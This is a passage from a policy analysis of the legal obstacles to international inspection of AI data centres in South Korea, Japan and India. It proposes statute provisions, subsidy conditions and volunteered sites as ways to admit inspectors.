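Even a willing owner might hesitate to cooperate. The risk depends on what the inspectors want to see. It is lowest for the chip count, because serial numbers and the number of chips in a rack reveal little about any customer's work.

Workload logs are more sensitive because they can show who rented the chips, when, and how large a job they ran. South Korea's cloud computing law forbids cloud companies to give "user information" to others without the user's consent, a court order or a judge's warrant. Violators face up to five years in prison. The term covers information that users store on the company's machines, which would include a customer's model and training data but probably not a log that the company writes to manage its chips. If so, the operator in Ulsan could show inspectors how long a job ran, but would risk prosecution if it let them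 open the job's files.

Controls on national core technology create a separate risk in South Korea. The industrial technology protection law covers technologies, notably semiconductors, that the government considers vital to the economy or national security. A company needs the government's approval to export a core technology that it developed with state money, and must report exports of other core technologies. Illegally taking core technology abroad carries at least three years in prison. Looking at finished chips in a server would hardly count as taking technology abroad, because it would not reveal how the chips were made. The law would matter much more if inspectors traced chips back to the factories of SK Hynix or Samsung. It is also unclear whether showing a secret to an international inspector in South Korea counts as exporting it, so a cautious company would first ask the ministry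 for a ruling, which it might not get in time if it had only 24 hours' notice of the inspection.

In Japan, SoftBank would have to consider the secrecy of communications, which both the Constitution and the Telecommunications Business Act protect. An employee who violates that secrecy can face up to three years in prison. Japan's export control law may also require a permit to give certain technical information to foreigners. In India, the Official Secrets Act, 1923 covers people who hold government contracts, so a data centre with a government customer could not safely show that customer's files to anyone without permission. The Information Technology Act also punishes a service provider that discloses personal information without consent or in breach of a contract, if the provider intends or expects the disclosure to cause wrongful loss or gain.

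The design of the monitoring device therefore matters legally as well as technically. A device that copies a sample of the network traffic might record communications, and South Korea's communications secrecy law punishes unlawful interception with one to ten years in prison. A sensor that measures a rack's power use is the safest device under present law because it records no communications, but it is also one of the least informative.

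Contracts with foreign customers also make it risky for an owner to cooperate voluntarily. A typical cloud contract requires the owner to keep customers' data confidential unless the law compels disclosure, and often to warn the customer before disclosing. If no law compels the owner to admit the inspectors, this exception does not apply, and an owner who cooperates may have to pay damages. A statute requiring the owner to admit them would protect the owner as well as the inspectors.

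Some foreign laws would remain an obstacle. Under Article 48 of the EU's data protection regulation, a foreign authority's order to hand over personal data generally needs a basis in an international agreement with the EU or one of its members. A company in Europe that used computers in Ulsan to train a model on personal data could cite this rule unless its government had also joined the AI agreement. Redacting personal data from the logs would solve most of the problem, because inspectors have less need to know whose data a customer processed than how much computing it used.

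### When the operator is an American company

American companies run much of the computing outside the United States. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 775 data-centre projects in 123 other countries. American operators account for 48% of the projects' total value, or three-quarters if the 36% with no identified operator is excluded. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share of total value is 56%.

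These are rough estimates from public reports, and project value is an imperfect measure of computing power. The data stop in the third quarter of 2024. At that time, Richardson and colleagues counted India and South Korea among the countries with more than $10 billion of projects that had no identifiable American or Chinese operator. The plans for Ulsan and Visakhapatnam came later and have given American companies a larger role in both countries.

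An American operator in India, such as Google, answers to both governments. India has authority because the building is on its territory, and the United States can give the company orders because it is American. Richardson and colleagues stress that a legal claim alone does not give a government control, which also depends on enforcement and the company's cooperation.

If both governments want the inspection, the US government could require Google to admit the inspectors, perhaps as a condition of letting the company export advanced chips. Google has far more to lose from a dispute over chip exports than from an Indian fine. This is a suggestion, as no existing export licence is known to contain such a condition.

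If India wants the inspection and the United States does not, Google may have a legal reason to resist part of it. The US Stored Communications Act bars companies that store or process data for the public from disclosing the contents of customers' communications, with limited exceptions. A demand from a foreign government or an international organisation does not normally qualify as an exception on its own. The ban is much looser for customer records that do not reveal contents, so Google could probably show inspectors its chip inventory and a list of jobs, but not a customer's stored files. Under US export rules, letting a foreigner examine equipment can also count as releasing technology if the examination reveals how the equipment works. The servers an inspector could open might therefore depend on the inspector's nationality.

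If the United States wants the inspection and India does not, the United States can use its own law to obtain the records but not to enter the building. The CLOUD Act of 2018 confirms that American providers must produce data under a valid US order wherever they store it. The Act serves criminal investigations and would not by itself authorise a treaty inspection, but a new American law could apply the same principle to workload logs. India would see entry to a hall in Visakhapatnam under American law alone as a violation of its territory, and Google's Indian staff would have to obey Indian law.

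In Ulsan, Amazon Web Services could also consider a claim under the free trade agreement between South Korea and the United States, which lets investors take the host government to arbitration. A claim over an order to switch off thousands of chips for months would be stronger than one over a brief chip count, which would be weak. The AI agreement should therefore state that such measures are legitimate.

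South Korea has partly solved the problem of companies with no office in the country. Foreign AI companies must appoint a local representative if, for example, they average a million South Korean users a day or have 10 billion won in annual AI revenue. Park describes the user test only as an average over the last quarter of the year. The representative submits the results of safety measures to the ministry. Inspectors could send a notice to the representative, who would probably not be able to let them into a server hall or give them access to the logs.

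### What a new statute would need

Each legislature could build an AI inspection law largely from provisions that are already in force:

| Matter | Model | Change for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment covered | Japan's Reactor Regulation Act, Article 2: defines controlled material through treaties, with the regulator publishing a list | List AI chips and the systems that connect them |
| Right of entry | The same Act, Article 68(8): any place that the IAEA designates | Name the new inspectorate and exclude homes |
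| Notice | South Korea's Nuclear Safety Act, Article 98(4): ties inspections to international commitments | State that the agreement's deadlines replace the seven-day rule |
| Practical help | India's chemical weapons Act, section 21: punishes wilful refusal of inspectors' requests | Include opening servers and retrieving logs |
| Business secrets | The same Act, section 44: punishes officials who leak them | Cover customers' secrets as well as the owner's |
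| Criminal cases | Japan's Article 68(6): inspection powers are not for criminal investigation | Extend the bar to what foreign inspectors find |

The statute should begin by stating that one of its purposes is to carry out the treaty. Courts look at a law's purpose to decide how officials may use it, and the purpose of Japan's AI Promotion Act is to improve lives and develop the economy. The purposes in Article 1 of the Reactor Regulation Act, as translated by Japanese Law Translation, include regulating controlled material "to execute treaties or other international agreements". If an AI law had similar wording, an owner could no longer object that officials were using a power meant for another purpose.

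Publishing the list of equipment separately from the statute suits AI well, because the regulator could add a new chip in weeks, whereas a legislature might need years to amend a definition. The statute would still have to set limits, or the regulator could extend inspections to ordinary office computers. It could, for example, let the regulator list only equipment that the agreement covers.

Inspectors also have to know where the equipment is. Japan requires makers of centrifuge parts to notify the regulator. A similar duty on anyone who installs more than an agreed number of AI chips would reveal most large sites before the first visit. Owners should also have to keep workload logs for a fixed period and preserve everything from the moment they receive notice of an inspection. Otherwise they could delete the logs in the 24 hours before the inspectors arrive.

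The power to attach a device needs the tightest wording. BSA, a software industry group, objected to a proposed EU rule that would let investigators "modify" the state of an AI system, because this might let them change how a running model behaves. It proposed "inspect" instead. It also opposed giving outside evaluators all the access that employees have without a test of whether the evaluators need it. Both objections are reasonable here. A statute could allow devices that observe power, temperature or agreed network data, and forbid any that can send commands to the chips. The owner should be able to examine a device before inspectors attach it, provided both sides then seal it.

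BSA's narrower wording has a drawback for chip counts, because switching off a server changes its state. The law should therefore list the few physical steps that inspectors may request and have the owner's engineers carry them out. It should also let the owner postpone a step for safety or to avoid serious damage to a customer's work, with the inspectors watching the equipment in the meantime.

To protect owners who cooperate, the statute would have to override conflicting secrecy laws and contracts, but only for what the inspection requires. Section 3 of India's chemical weapons Act, which gives treaty provisions force despite other Indian laws, is a useful model. Such a provision cannot override American or European law, so each state in the agreement would have to pass a matching exemption for its own companies.

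Copying the penalties from nuclear law would be a mistake because the fines are too small. SoftBank agreed to pay about 100 billion yen for the Sakai site, and the 1 million yen fine for refusing the IAEA is 0.001% of that. Even Japan's maximum corporate fine for refusing a nuclear safety inspection, 100 million yen, is only 0.1%. India's chemical weapons authority can have a company's electricity cut off, which may be a better model. Cutting the power would stop both a data centre's income and any forbidden job running on its AI chips. But hospitals and banks may use the same building, so the statute should require power to be cut first to the disputed server hall and give the owner a quick hearing before a judge.

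### Three ways to get inspectors in

Besides passing a general statute, governments could make access for inspectors a condition of subsidies and licences, or let owners volunteer it. Any comparison of these routes is inference, because no state has yet tried any of them for international AI inspections.

| Route | Coverage | Likely speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| General inspection statute | Every site that the agreement covers, including undeclared ones | One to several years | Companies and legislators can delay or narrow it |
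| Conditions on subsidies or licences | Companies that want money or permission | Months for a new subsidy scheme | Owners who need neither are outside it |
| List of volunteered facilities | Sites that owners or governments offer | Weeks to months | A cheat will not volunteer the relevant site |

**A general statute** is the only route that would give inspectors a right to enter an undeclared site against the owner's wishes. South Korea's experience suggests that progress towards one might be uneven. By Park's account, lawmakers introduced the first AI Basic Act bill in July 2021, it lapsed in 2024, and the Assembly passed a new version that December. This took almost three and a half years, but the investigation clause took a day. An inspection law should not go through that quickly, because courts in all three countries would look for clear limits in it.

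**Conditions.** None of the three states appears to license AI data centres in the way it licenses reactors, so subsidies offer more leverage for now. In Japan, a 1955 law on subsidies lets officials enter a recipient's premises, inspect its records and question staff. The fine for refusing is at most 30,000 yen, but a company that breaks the subsidy's conditions may have to repay the money. In 2024 the government approved up to 42.1 billion yen for SoftBank's AI computing equipment. The risk of having to repay a sum like that would be a far stronger incentive to admit inspectors than any fine in the nuclear law.

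Article 25 of South Korea's AI Basic Act allows administrative and financial support for AI data centres, and India subsidises computing for researchers and start-ups through its IndiaAI Mission. Both governments could make future support conditional on admitting named international inspectors. They would need to state this condition openly from the start, because adding it to money already granted would risk a lawsuit. Japan's subsidy law allows only conditions that serve the purpose of the subsidy.

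Subsidy conditions can also extend to customers. A subsidised operator could include a clause in every new cloud contract allowing inspectors to see specified logs, which would remove the problem of consent. Some customers would then choose another provider, and those most anxious to avoid inspection would be the most likely to leave, so even thorough inspections of the subsidised sites might reveal little.

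A state could volunteer AI facilities for inspection one at a time without opening the rest, as India's nuclear agreement allows it to do with nuclear facilities. Governments could start with publicly owned computers such as Japan's ABCI, which have no private owner who could refuse. A private company might join to reassure foreign customers or to show that it has nothing to hide. Its consent would give inspectors the right to enter, and a contract with the government could set the terms, including compensation if the company withdrew early.

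The obvious way to cheat would be to move chips from a listed hall to an unlisted one. An AI list could therefore cover chips as well as buildings, so that a listed chip stayed open to inspection wherever its owner moved it, much as safeguards in India follow nuclear material into unlisted plants. But if the new building belonged to someone who had not agreed to inspection, inspectors would again need a statute to enter.

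Volunteered sites would also be good places to work out the details of that statute, much as South Korea and the IAEA rehearsed unannounced reactor inspections before introducing them. Inspectors could rehearse at a listed data centre to find out how long it takes to open 300 servers, whether the logs match the power readings, and how many customers object. The legislature could then set deadlines that inspectors and engineers had already shown they could meet.
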